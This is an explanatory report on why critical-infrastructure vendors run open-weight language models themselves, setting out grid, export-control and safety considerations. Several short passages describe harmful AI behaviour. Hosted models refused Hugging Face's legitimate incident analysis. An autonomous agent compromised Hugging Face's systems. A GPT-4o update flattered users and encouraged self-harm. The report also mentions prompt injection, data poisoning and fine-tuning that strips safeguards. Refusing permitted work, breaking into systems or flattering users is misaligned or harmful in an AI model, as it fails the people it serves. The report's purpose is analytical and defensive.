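# Why regulated critical-infrastructure vendors run open-weight AI models themselves, and what that means for safety

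## Hosted models, self-hosted models and the companies that choose between them

Power grids, hospitals, defence programmes and other critical infrastructure depend on outside companies for much of their equipment and software. Some of those companies now build large language models into what they sell. The usual way is to send each question over the internet to a model that another company runs. Suppliers to regulated customers often download a model instead and run it on machines that they or the customer control, usually giving compliance as the reason. This practice raises the questions of whether the rules actually require it and how it affects safety, since the developer of a downloaded model cannot monitor how people use it, correct it or take it back.

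The vendor is the company that supplies the operator, and the operator is the utility, hospital, plant or agency that runs the infrastructure. The provider is the company that serves a hosted model and can change, monitor or withdraw it.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. Running the finished model is called inference. The program takes a text, computes which token (a word or fragment of a word) should come next, adds it to the text and repeats. Inference does not change the weights, so a model does not learn from the questions people ask it unless someone trains it further. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge.

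An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Gillin (2026) points out in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the developer may still withhold the training data and methods, and that the licence may restrict commercial use. A closed model's weights stay with its developer and the developer's chosen partners. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using an open-weight model to owning and using a closed one to renting. The comparison seems fair as far as control goes, though its author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed a public letter in favour of open weights.

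An organization that hosts its own model needs the hardware to run it. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at University Hospital Bonn in Germany set out to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, on one server with eight graphics processors of 80 gigabytes each. At one byte per weight, the model needs 671 gigabytes, but the eight processors hold only 640. The team therefore used quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits but loses some precision. An inference server (the software that loads the weights and answers requests) then produced about 25 tokens a second. Radiologists gave the system a median of 10 out of 10 for stability and 7 for speed. Newer and smaller open-weight models often fit on a single processor, so hardware is becoming less of an obstacle.

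Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often the vendor's own. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which the software combines with them at inference. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) describes a case from Wisconsin's transport department. Plans for managing traffic around roadworks include locations, construction timelines and detour routes, so the researchers ran both fine-tuning and inference on local institutional machines.

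### Four arrangements

A vendor that wants a language model in its product can get one in four ways.

| Arrangement | Whose machines run it | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public hosted API | The provider's, or a cloud company's | The provider, and anyone else if the model is open-weight |
| Hosted model in an authorised cloud | A cloud company's, in a region that a government has approved for its own or defence data | The provider and the cloud company |
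| Closed model on site | The customer's | The developer, which installs a copy under contract |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The vendor's or the operator's | Anyone who has downloaded it |

With a public hosted API, the vendor's software sends a prompt over the network and gets an answer back. The contract sets how long the provider keeps the prompt and answer; under "zero data retention", it stores neither after answering. The model may well be open-weight, because the term describes the model, not where it runs. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks host open-weight models for customers, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that enterprises will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting.

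Authorised clouds restrict where the machines are located and who may staff them. In a related case, Sandia, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, gave employees a chat tool in May 2024 built on its own instance of ChatGPT, inside its own portion of Microsoft's Azure cloud (Sandia Lab News, 2025). The project manager said that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or answers, so staff may enter certain kinds of sensitive unclassified information.

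The best-documented case of a closed model running on a customer's site is at Los Alamos, another of the three laboratories. OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's supercomputer, and in August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was running there. Venado is on a classified network, and researchers from all three laboratories share it. Because o3 is a closed model, its use at Los Alamos is not evidence of demand for open weights, although writers on self-hosting often cite the laboratory. A blog post on tianpan.co, for example, does so just before its advice on running open-weight models.

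Lawrence Livermore, the third laboratory, does run open-weight models itself. They became generally available in all three of its computing centre's network zones in April 2025, according to Otto Venezuela's *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa* (2025). Under the laboratory's current user guide (LLNL), staff may use models such as Llama and Mistral to process data up to the classification of each zone. They can also use commercial models, including OpenAI's, through a managed gateway. The gateway may carry controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is US government information that is not secret but that its holders must protect with set security controls. It may not carry classified or personal data. The laboratory therefore uses both hosted and self-hosted models and chooses between them according to the sensitivity of the data. *OnPrem.LLM* (2025) presents a software toolkit for defence,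 healthcare and similar fields that runs models locally by default but can also call approved cloud services.

### Who carries the duty

Most rules on critical infrastructure bind the operator. A regulator audits the utility, which has to show who could access its systems and the information about them. The rules reach the vendor indirectly, through a clause in a purchase contract, a security questionnaire or a request for evidence before an audit. Utilities under the same standard may write different clauses, so a vendor with many customers has a reason to build for the strictest. But export controls apply to whoever holds the controlled information, and medical device law applies directly to the manufacturer.

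The Bonn hospital is an example of what an operator has to settle before staff can use a model. Its data protection officer asked for a written assessment and capped the storage of chats at 30 days. The information security officer required a live audit. The works council agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that nobody collected usage statistics to monitor employees. The compliance department concluded that the EU's AI Act made the hospital a "deployer" of the model, which carries lighter obligations than being a "provider", and required staff to take an AI literacy course before getting access. A vendor selling to the hospital would have had to satisfy all of these offices, though few of their demands come from a law that names the vendor.

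### A relay maker and its assistant

A hypothetical company makes protective relays, which measure current and voltage on a power line and, when they detect a fault, signal a circuit breaker to open, usually within a fraction of a second. A relay can cut off healthy lines if its settings are too sensitive, or let equipment burn if they are not sensitive enough. The company wants to sell a maintenance assistant to several electric utilities and a naval shipyard. When a technician asked why a relay had tripped, the assistant would find the right pages of the manual, read the event record and suggest what to check. It would only give advice and could not change settings.

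The assistant would see:

- the company's own manuals, firmware notes and repair histories, including faults it has not made public;
- the utilities' relay settings and event records;
- substation diagrams, network addresses and access details. Some of this would be BES Cyber System Information (BCSI), meaning information that could help an attacker reach or harm a computer system whose failure or misuse would affect the North American bulk electric system within 15 minutes;
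- drawings and specifications of a warship's electrical protection. Some would be technical data, information about defence articles whose release to foreign persons the US arms export rules (ITAR) control;
- shipyard procedures and contract papers that count as CUI;
- technicians' names, the questions they type, the answers and the server's logs.

Self-hosting a model creates a new store of sensitive text that is easy to overlook. Nowak and colleagues found that chat histories, prompts and logs needed their own access controls and retention limits.

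### Four hazards

A technician may act on a wrong answer, and the Bonn team collected some evidence on when serious errors are likely. For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists used the model through ten fixed templates. They then reported any critical errors, meaning false statements or omissions that could harm a patient if nobody corrected them. Three of the 16 who had it draft a conclusion from imaging findings reported at least one, as did two of the 18 who had it correct or improve a report. They reported none for six tasks, including translation and simplification. The numbers are small and come from a questionnaire, and the model is no longer recent. A similar pattern is still plausible for relays, because restating a page of the manual resembles translation, and proposing a new trip setting resembles drafting a conclusion.

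Insiders can misuse a model even when it works as intended. A contractor with a valid login could ask which settings would leave a line unprotected without raising an alarm, or have the assistant collect every diagram of one substation.

An outsider may also attack through the model or its server. The LLNL guide warns of prompt injection, in which the model treats text hidden in a document as an instruction, and of data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in the documents the model searches. The model file itself can also be used in an attack. The laboratory rates the safetensors format as low risk and PyTorch's older format as high risk, because the older format relies on pickle, a way of storing data that can execute code when a program opens the file. Bonn built its clinical pilot on a DeepSeek model. The laboratory bars DeepSeek's models, including downloaded weights, from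 any device that can reach the US Department of Energy's network.

Self-hosting is supposed to prevent data leaks. Nowak and colleagues do not think local hardware is enough, since a software flaw, a wrong setting or a compromised component can still let data out. They put the model on an internal network with no route to the outside, added firewall rules and wrote a monitor that shuts the software down if a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible. The monitor recorded no such event during the pilot. A hospital that downloads the same weights but doesn't add these safeguards has much less protection.

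### How common the practice is

The number of regulated vendors that self-host open-weight models is unknown. The general enterprise surveys of 2025 and 2026 do not separate these vendors from other companies, and much of the published material on the subject comes from firms that sell on-site AI.

Two surveys by investors suggest that large companies lean towards closed, hosted models. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 495 US decision makers for Menlo Ventures and put open-source models at 11% of the enterprise market, down from 19% a year earlier. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for the investment firm a16z. About 80% were comfortable with AI laboratories hosting their models directly, up from about 40% in March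 2024, and those who preferred closed models gave data security as one reason. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, and a16z has one in OpenAI. Menlo's market-share figures also approximate spending on API use, so they could easily miss models running on a company's own servers.

More recent figures point the other way, at least for open weights. Constellation Research reports that on Vercel's gateway, which passes requests to many hosted models, open-weight models rose from about 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 62% on 22 August. In June they accounted for 29% of tokens but under 4% of spending, which partly explains why measures of volume and spending differ so much. These figures don't measure self-hosting, because somebody else hosts the models that the gateway's users reach. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. Among 500 decision makers at US companies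 with 5,000 or more employees, 45% thought a shift towards "open-source or self-hosted models" was likely within a year. However, the question combines open-source models with self-hosted ones and asks about plans, not current use.

Surveys by sellers give higher figures. Cloudian, which sells on-site storage, says in its *2026 Enterprise AI Infrastructure Survey Report* that 93% of enterprises are moving AI work back from the public cloud or evaluating the idea. Frontier Enterprise reports a survey by Broadcom, which sells private-cloud software, in which 56% of enterprises run or plan to run production inference on private cloud. Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns* cites research by Schneider Electric, another supplier, and the analyst firm Omdia, in which 55% choose on-site infrastructure. All three figures concern where AI runs,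 not which models run there. Sales pages make stronger claims. Oxmaint's *Energy & Utilities On-Prem AI* calls cloud AI a growing "NERC liability", referring to the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid. Emerson Automation Experts' *From Cloud to Control Layer* also promotes small on-site models for power plants, but concedes that cloud models are today's standard. That admission probably deserves more weight than the percentages because it goes against the seller's interest.

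The named deployment most like the relay maker's is at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California operated by the utility PG&E. The vendor is Atomic Canyon, a start-up whose product searches and summarises documents. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* repeats a description of the deployment as the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), which draws on interviews with both companies, reports that the system runs on eight Nvidia H100 processors at the plant without cloud access, so that sensitive internal documents stay on site. The models, called FERMI, are open-source, but Atomic Canyon developed them itself with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so the case differs somewhat from that of a vendor downloading someone else's general model. Atomic Canyon's chief executive said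 the company has no official relationship with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and briefs it voluntarily. PG&E, rather than Atomic Canyon, vouched for compliance with the federal requirements on nuclear information.

Utilities will probably buy such products more often than build them. In a survey by National Grid Partners, a utility's investment arm, 42% of utilities planned targeted AI deployments within two years, Utility Dive reports. Pradeep Tagare, the firm's head of investments, told the outlet that most utilities lack the in-house expertise to do the work alone. Deloitte's April 2025 survey of 60 US power company executives provides the most useful figures on why utilities choose where to run AI, though it covered AI computing in general. Most companies used both cloud services and their own machines. Deloitte says utilities favour their own data centres partly because of data residency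 and privacy laws and partly because of ratemaking, through which a regulated utility can earn a return on equipment it owns. Sixty per cent planned to start moving AI work off the cloud within a year, as costs rose. But 52% would not consider moving until the cloud cost more than 1.25 to 1.75 times the alternative, a threshold that makes little sense for work that the law already keeps out of the cloud.

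## Three views on whether these companies should run their own models

Where the law leaves a choice, people disagree about whether vendors should run their own models. Supporters say self-hosting gives a company control over its data and over the model's behavior and availability. Critics reply that hosted providers monitor for misuse, filter dangerous requests and fix faults, and that few vendors could match them. A third group, mostly people who work on security rules for the electricity grid, thinks the rules allow more use of hosted services than vendors assume, or should do so.

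Few of the best-known advocates have regulated vendors in mind. Most are arguing about whether developers should release their models' weights. The relay maker is deciding whether to host a model whose weights anyone can already download, so a sound argument about release may have little bearing on its choice.

### Control over data, behaviour and continuity

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) makes the broadest case for control. Its signatories wanted to head off restrictions that US officials were reportedly considering on Chinese open-weight models. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic's lonely island*, names NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the letter's leader, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. NVIDIA's copy has 25 signatories, but by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270, including OpenAI,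 Google, Amazon and Siemens. Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argue that open weights let an organization control its own data, test and adapt a model to its needs, run it wherever the business requires and avoid dependence on a single provider. On security, they argue that defenders need models similar in strength to the advanced AI that attackers already use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that restrictions would not necessarily keep open-weight models from adversaries.

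For the relay maker, control would mean that its unpublished fault histories never leave its own or its customers' machines. It could also keep the assistant on the exact model version it has tested until it decides to change, a practice called version pinning. And it would keep its model if a provider retired or had to withdraw the hosted equivalent, as happened when Washington pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*).

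A hosted model may also refuse legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and signed the letter, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had compromised parts of its systems. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the company's staff wanted to use AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The hosted models they tried first refused requests containing real attack commands and malicious code because, by Hugging Face's account, the safeguards classified the material as a hacking attempt. The team completed the analysis with a self-hosted copy of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and the evidence stayed on the company's own machines.

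A utility investigating a break-in could run into the same refusals. But this is one incident, described by Hugging Face, which has an interest in open weights. Even so, it recommended self-hosting only as a reserve: leave the safeguards on hosted models in place, and keep a vetted self-hosted model for work that the hosted models refuse.

In the letter, the signatories also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not say that nobody can recall a flawed model, but that is effectively true of copies people have already downloaded. A supporter of self-hosting would probably answer that this makes the supply secure, because the developer cannot take away a good model either.

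Many signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. NVIDIA sells the processors, and Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo sell the servers. OpenAI's and Google's interests are less clear, because both depend on selling access to closed models, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the big AI companies' support was genuine. Siemens, which makes protective relays among other products, is the signatory most like the hypothetical relay maker. No electric utility signed, though utilities would carry the legal duty on the grid.

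### What a hosted provider adds

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the better arguments against self-hosting, though it comes from people with a stake in open weights. It was written for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM. It counts local deployment among the benefits of open weights, for sensitive data that must stay on the premises and for places without a reliable connection. But it also points out that a host can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only if the companies that built on it adopt it. If many products rely on the same few models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them.

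Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the fullest account of what a provider can do that a developer of open weights cannot. Four of the 22 authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and one works at Hugging Face. The paper starts with the filters a provider puts around its model to check each request and answer. These are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can switch them off or never install them. Training also builds refusals of certain requests into the weights, but fine-tuning can undo that training, sometimes by accident. A provider also knows its customers, watches their traffic for misuse and can close an account, but nobody can monitor use this way when a model runs on thousands of private machines.

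The last step in the argument is that a developer can repair a model it hosts, but not the copies other people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. But OpenAI had also pushed the faulty update to its users, and a company running its own pinned copy of a model would have received neither the fault nor the repair.

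Casper and colleagues value open weights for research and set out 16 technical problems that, if solved, would make them safer. Much of their concern is with people who want to do harm, whereas a relay maker has no reason to strip the safeguards from its own product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and treats highly motivated malicious actors as the greater concern.

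The relay maker's remaining risks are narrower but still serious. The company might weaken the model's safeguards while fine-tuning on repair records, or leave out filters because nobody on the project has built one. If a contractor asked which settings would leave a line unprotected, the request would appear only in one utility's logs, which might go unread.

Anthropic has made the best-known case for caution among the laboratories. In *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that it is very difficult to put guardrails on these models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He doubts the open letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while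 a defence would take years to build.

However, Amodei does not advise businesses against open-weight models. He agrees with the letter that they give customers greater control, and he opposes banning US companies from using Chinese ones, partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His argument therefore supports strict testing before release much more than it supports keeping a relay maker on a hosted API.

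Anthropic also has an obvious interest, since it sells access to closed models and, according to Axios, is heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily meet. Amodei's opposition to a ban does not fit this charge well, because he says a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition. Costly testing rules could still favour a large laboratory.

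*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects on more technical grounds that closed models are also vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report in a footnote that several harmful fine-tuning experiments used the fine-tuning services that providers sell. But a provider can inspect the training data and close the service, so provider hosting probably gives some protection, though less than a simple contrast between open and closed models suggests.

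### Rules that allow hosting, or ought to

In the argument about rules, people often claim both that existing rules already allow more hosting than vendors think and that any rules that hinder it should change. Several of the best-informed people in the electricity industry doubt the first claim but agree with the second.

Lew Folkerth, a former auditor, is a consultant at ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the grid standards. He sits on the team drafting cloud-ready standards for NERC, though he speaks only for himself. In *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (2026), he argues that staying out of the cloud is itself becoming a risk. Vendors are moving their products there, and security software that runs on site is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. The current rules require a utility to identify each programmable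 device and protect the network around it, which makes little sense for a service that runs on a cloud company's shared machines. The team's task is to allow cloud use without requiring it.

Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the grid standards since 2013, explains the obstacle in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*. The standards never mention the cloud, so they apply to cloud systems in full. He imagines a utility that follows its supplier of security monitoring software to the cloud. Six months later, the utility has to show auditors that the software meets about 70 requirements, but the cloud company declines to supply much of the proof. The utility ends up buying an on-site product that is probably worse and more expensive.

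Alrich also imagines the cloud company's argument. The company has spent millions on recognised security audits and on approval under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising the cloud services it uses. It believes those audits cover every risk in the grid standards and more, but NERC does not accept audits by other organisations as evidence. This is the strongest argument for authorised clouds, because if Alrich is right, the barrier is about paperwork and has little to do with security. He thinks eight small wording changes would remove it and that the drafting team has overcomplicated the problem.

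So for systems that monitor or operate the grid, Alrich's account supports changing the rules but not the idea that vendors have misread them. But utilities can probably keep information about those systems (BCSI) in the cloud, since Christopher Mejia of Texas RE, another regional body, names two standards that apply to it there (Mejia, in *Grid Transformation*). The relay maker's assistant reads diagrams and gives advice but cannot change a setting. Its supporters would argue that it only handles information, though a cautious compliance officer might disagree.

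The US Department of Energy strengthened the case for cloud hosting on 1 December 2026, when it published a voluntary guide to using cloud services in energy operations. Duke Energy, Southern Company and other operators helped write it. In Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, the consultant Patrick Miller calls the guide the most thorough work he has seen from the department on the subject. But the guide does not assume that the cloud suits every use, and its disclaimer rules out regulatory use. Miller concludes that the compliance questions have not changed.

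Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM also took part in that working group, and all four signed the open letter. The two are compatible, since a cloud company can earn money whether a customer buys a hosted model or rents machines to run an open-weight one. Their support for either position is therefore little evidence of which is safer.

### Release according to risk

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, takes a middle position. It proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay open to everyone. A model that exceeds set danger thresholds but has clear scientific value would either go only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do now, or run in a closed environment where researchers can use it without getting the weights. If nobody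 can release a model safely, its developer should not release it.

The open letter's signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues think that waiting for such harm could be a serious mistake, because nobody can undo a release. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and Amodei's call for testing before release puts him closer to Özcan and colleagues.

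Tiered release would probably change little for the relay maker at first. An assistant that finds pages in a manual does not need a model near any danger threshold, so suitable weights would remain openly available. Tiered release would cause difficulty later if stronger models required verified access while attackers kept using whatever was available. Özcan and colleagues limit restricted downloads to credentialed researchers and do not say whether a supplier to power grids could qualify. Their scheme also depends on every leading developer following it, and they acknowledge that one company can publish what another would withhold.

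### Where the views part

Supporters and critics of self-hosting disagree on six questions, and someone could reasonably side with the supporters on some and the critics on others.

- What do the rules require? The answer may differ between a warship drawing, a substation diagram and a patient's record, and between storing information and operating equipment. Where a rule does forbid hosting, the remaining questions matter only for how to self-host well.
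- Which supply is more dependable? A vendor with its own copy does not need a provider's permission to keep using it. It does need working hardware, people who can maintain the server and a developer that goes on releasing new models. Folkerth quotes NERC's view that cloud services can offer more resilience and redundancy, which is also a kind of continuity.
- How much is provider-side monitoring worth here? This is the provider's automated and human review of traffic for misuse across all its customers. It might catch an attack that one utility would miss. But Tse and colleagues note that a provider has only a narrow view of what its customers do with a model, and a utility knows which technician ought to be asking about which substation.
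- Do safeguards survive when the vendor holds the weights? Some matter more than others in this setting. A relay technician will rarely test a model's refusal to discuss pathogens, but its resistance to instructions hidden in a document could matter every day.
- Do fixes arrive? A provider can change a hosted model for everyone overnight, for better or worse. A fix for a self-hosted model has to pass from the developer to the vendor and then to each operator, and any of them can hold it up. An operator may want some of that delay, because it would rather test a change before technicians rely on it.
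- Can a middle arrangement keep most of the benefits of both? An authorised cloud might satisfy the rules and still leave a provider in charge of repairs. A closed model on the customer's own machines might keep the data in, but if the network is fully isolated, the developer can't see misuse there any more than it could with open weights.

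## Do export controls and defence contract rules forbid hosted models?

US law does not ban hosted models from defence work. Export rules restrict who may see certain information and where, and contract rules set a security standard for any cloud service that handles it. An ordinary commercial API will often fail to meet at least one of these requirements. But a hosted service can meet both if it runs in the United States with the right staff and authorisation, so a vendor that says the law requires it to self-host is probably overstating the requirement.

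### What counts as an export

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military equipment on its US Munitions List and technical data about that equipment. Technical data is roughly the information, in any form, that someone would need to design, build, operate, repair or modify an item on the list. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* points out that source code, a training dataset or a design discussion on Zoom can raise the same export-control problem as a blueprint. A technician's question to a chatbot can also raise it if the question quotes a controlled drawing.

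Sending technical data out of the United States is an export. So is releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee, so an engineer on a temporary work visa usually counts as one. The term also includes foreign companies and governments.

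Release means letting a foreign person see or learn the data, whether by showing them a drawing or by discussing the data. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), a notice that took effect in March 2020, extended the term to include using a password or decryption key to give a foreign person access to readable technical data, or to decrypt the data abroad. Each of these needs a licence or an exemption.

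### Why encryption does not usually help

Hosted services routinely encrypt their traffic, and ITAR has an exemption for encrypted data in section 120.54 (eCFR, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, as of June 2026). The data must be unclassified, and the encryption must meet a US government standard or be at least comparable to AES-128, a common cipher. Nobody may intentionally send the data to, or store it in, a prohibited country such as China.

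The data must also be encrypted end to end, which means it stays encrypted from the sender's secure network to the intended recipient's, and no third party may receive the means of decryption. A company can therefore store encrypted drawings on a cloud provider's disks, even in most foreign countries, as long as it does not share the keys.

Inference is different because the provider's server has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it, so the provider has the means of decryption. A provider that is a US person in the United States can count as the intended recipient instead of a third party. But sending technical data to such a provider from inside the country is lawful even without the encryption exemption.

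Several commenters asked the State Department to let services briefly decrypt data on its way to the recipient for processing such as anti-virus scans or spell-checking. The department refused in 2019, because the data must stay encrypted whenever it is outside an authorised security boundary. It did not rule on language models, but they have to process the text at least as thoroughly as a spell-checker does, so the department would probably not treat them more leniently. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *U.S. State Department Opens the Door to Use Encryption Carve-Out*, also reads the rule as excluding any service that reveals the data in clear text along the way.

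The department also declined to exempt tokenization, which here means replacing words or drawings with random placeholders (unrelated to a model's tokens), because it had no official standard for assessing the method. This affects products that mask part numbers and names before sending a prompt off-site. The rules don't apply to a masked prompt that no longer contains any technical data, but masking doesn't exempt a prompt that still does.

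Some newer processors can run a model inside a sealed area of memory that the cloud provider's staff cannot read. The 2019 notice leaves open whether the provider then has the "means of decryption".

### A service run by US persons

Another paragraph of section 120.54 is much more useful to a vendor that wants hosting, because it exempts the transfer of technical data from a person in the United States to a US person in the United States. In the 2019 notice, the State Department called such a transfer between two US persons "unequivocally not a controlled event". The exemption does not depend on encryption or on who owns the computer. A US company can therefore host a model for a defence supplier without an export licence, provided that the data stays in the country and no foreign person gains access to it.

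The proviso is hard to meet. A company incorporated in the United States is a US person, but a foreign national on its staff is not, and letting that employee see the data is a deemed export. Large providers employ engineers of many nationalities and often support their systems from several countries. They may also have people read prompts that an automated filter has flagged as possible misuse. This monitoring is one of the main safety arguments for hosting, but if a reviewer on a work visa opened a flagged prompt containing a warship drawing, that could count as an export. A provider can avoid this by using only US persons for that work, and customers of an authorised cloud are partly paying for this staffing.

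*ITAR, AI Agents, and Controlled Technical Data*, published by the data-security software seller Kiteworks, warns that a hosted model may involve a deemed export if foreign nationals have administrative access to the systems behind it. The warning has a sound basis, because the rules require authorisation before anyone gives a foreign person a password or key that could open the readable data, even if that person never uses it. But the rule concerns who has access, so it applies equally to a vendor's own servers. A relay company that self-hosts its model would still need authorisation before giving the administrator's password to an engineer on a work visa.

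Self-hosting does make the staffing easier to check, because a vendor knows whom it employs but has to rely on a cloud provider's assurances about its staff. Commenters asked the State Department in 2019 to accept a cloud company's contractual promise that it would not store data in prohibited countries. The department refused and said it would review possible violations case by case. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that civil liability for export violations is strict, so an honest mistake can still be a violation. A cautious compliance officer might choose self-hosting for that reason alone, although the law does not require it.

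Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department has given authoritative guidance on model outputs, according to an article in Just Security. The article argues that a model's answer can be technical data even when no person wrote it, because the definition depends on content. The Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR expert to test this by asking plain questions of models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not check the answers by building anything, so the result shows only that the problem exists.

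Just Security argues that, for closed models, it is most defensible to treat the company that develops and deploys the model as the "exporter". It leaves open-weight models aside, but the same reasoning would seem to make a self-hosting vendor responsible for what its assistant tells a foreign technician, since the vendor decides who gets access. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories manage their foreign staff with a technology control plan, which combines logs, staff screening and limits on access. Defence suppliers have used such plans for years and could extend them to an assistant.

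### Dual-use technology

Most items not on the Munitions List fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department runs. The EAR cover "dual-use" technology, meaning civilian technology with possible military uses, and much ordinary commercial technology that needs no licence for most destinations. They also treat disclosing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The State Department modelled its encryption exemption on the one in the EAR.

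The EAR are less strict than ITAR in two respects. Their rule on passwords and keys applies only to someone who knows that their action will result in a release, a condition the State Department declined to include in ITAR. The EAR also exclude "published" information, which Just Security says includes anything on a public website that readers are free to pass on. ITAR's equivalent, the "public domain", depends on a narrower list of channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. A relay manual that anyone can download is therefore outside the EAR, and its maker can send it to any hosted model.

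People who argue that hosting is lawful often cite three Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which address what the user receives from the provider. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the opinions hold that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm says that industry relies on them widely and that they remain on the department's website. The relay maker's main concern is the information it sends to the provider, and the opinions do not make it lawful to send a controlled drawing to foreign staff.

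The opinions would help the relay maker if it let a utility in another country use its assistant over the internet. Under them, access to the software would not be an export, though an answer containing controlled technology still could be. The position on access is now less certain, because Mayer Brown says that a June 2026 order to Anthropic treated API access as something the department can license. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit power over remote access.

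### Controls on the weights

The US government has also tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry called ECCN 4E091 to the department's list of controlled items. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement did not cover open weights, because weights that anyone can download are "published".

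The Commerce Department told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is still on the books, although the title of Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* calls this a rescission. The department's explanation is that the rule stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department formally repeals it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

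None of this gives a domestic vendor much reason to choose open weights. Nobody is enforcing the control, and it covered the movement of weights, which a customer of a hosted API never receives. It might have mattered to a developer that wanted to install a very large closed model at a customer's site abroad.

ITAR could matter more once a vendor fine-tunes a model on technical data. The federal definition of a "defense article", as reprinted by CustomsMobile, includes technical data stored in any physical form and "models, mockups or other items" that reveal technical data. "Models" here almost certainly means physical ones, but a weights file fits the test of revealing technical data fairly well. Fine-tuning can make a model memorise parts of its training text, especially when the dataset is small and repeated many times. The weights file reveals technical data if a user can get, for example,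 the trip settings of a warship's breakers by asking the model.

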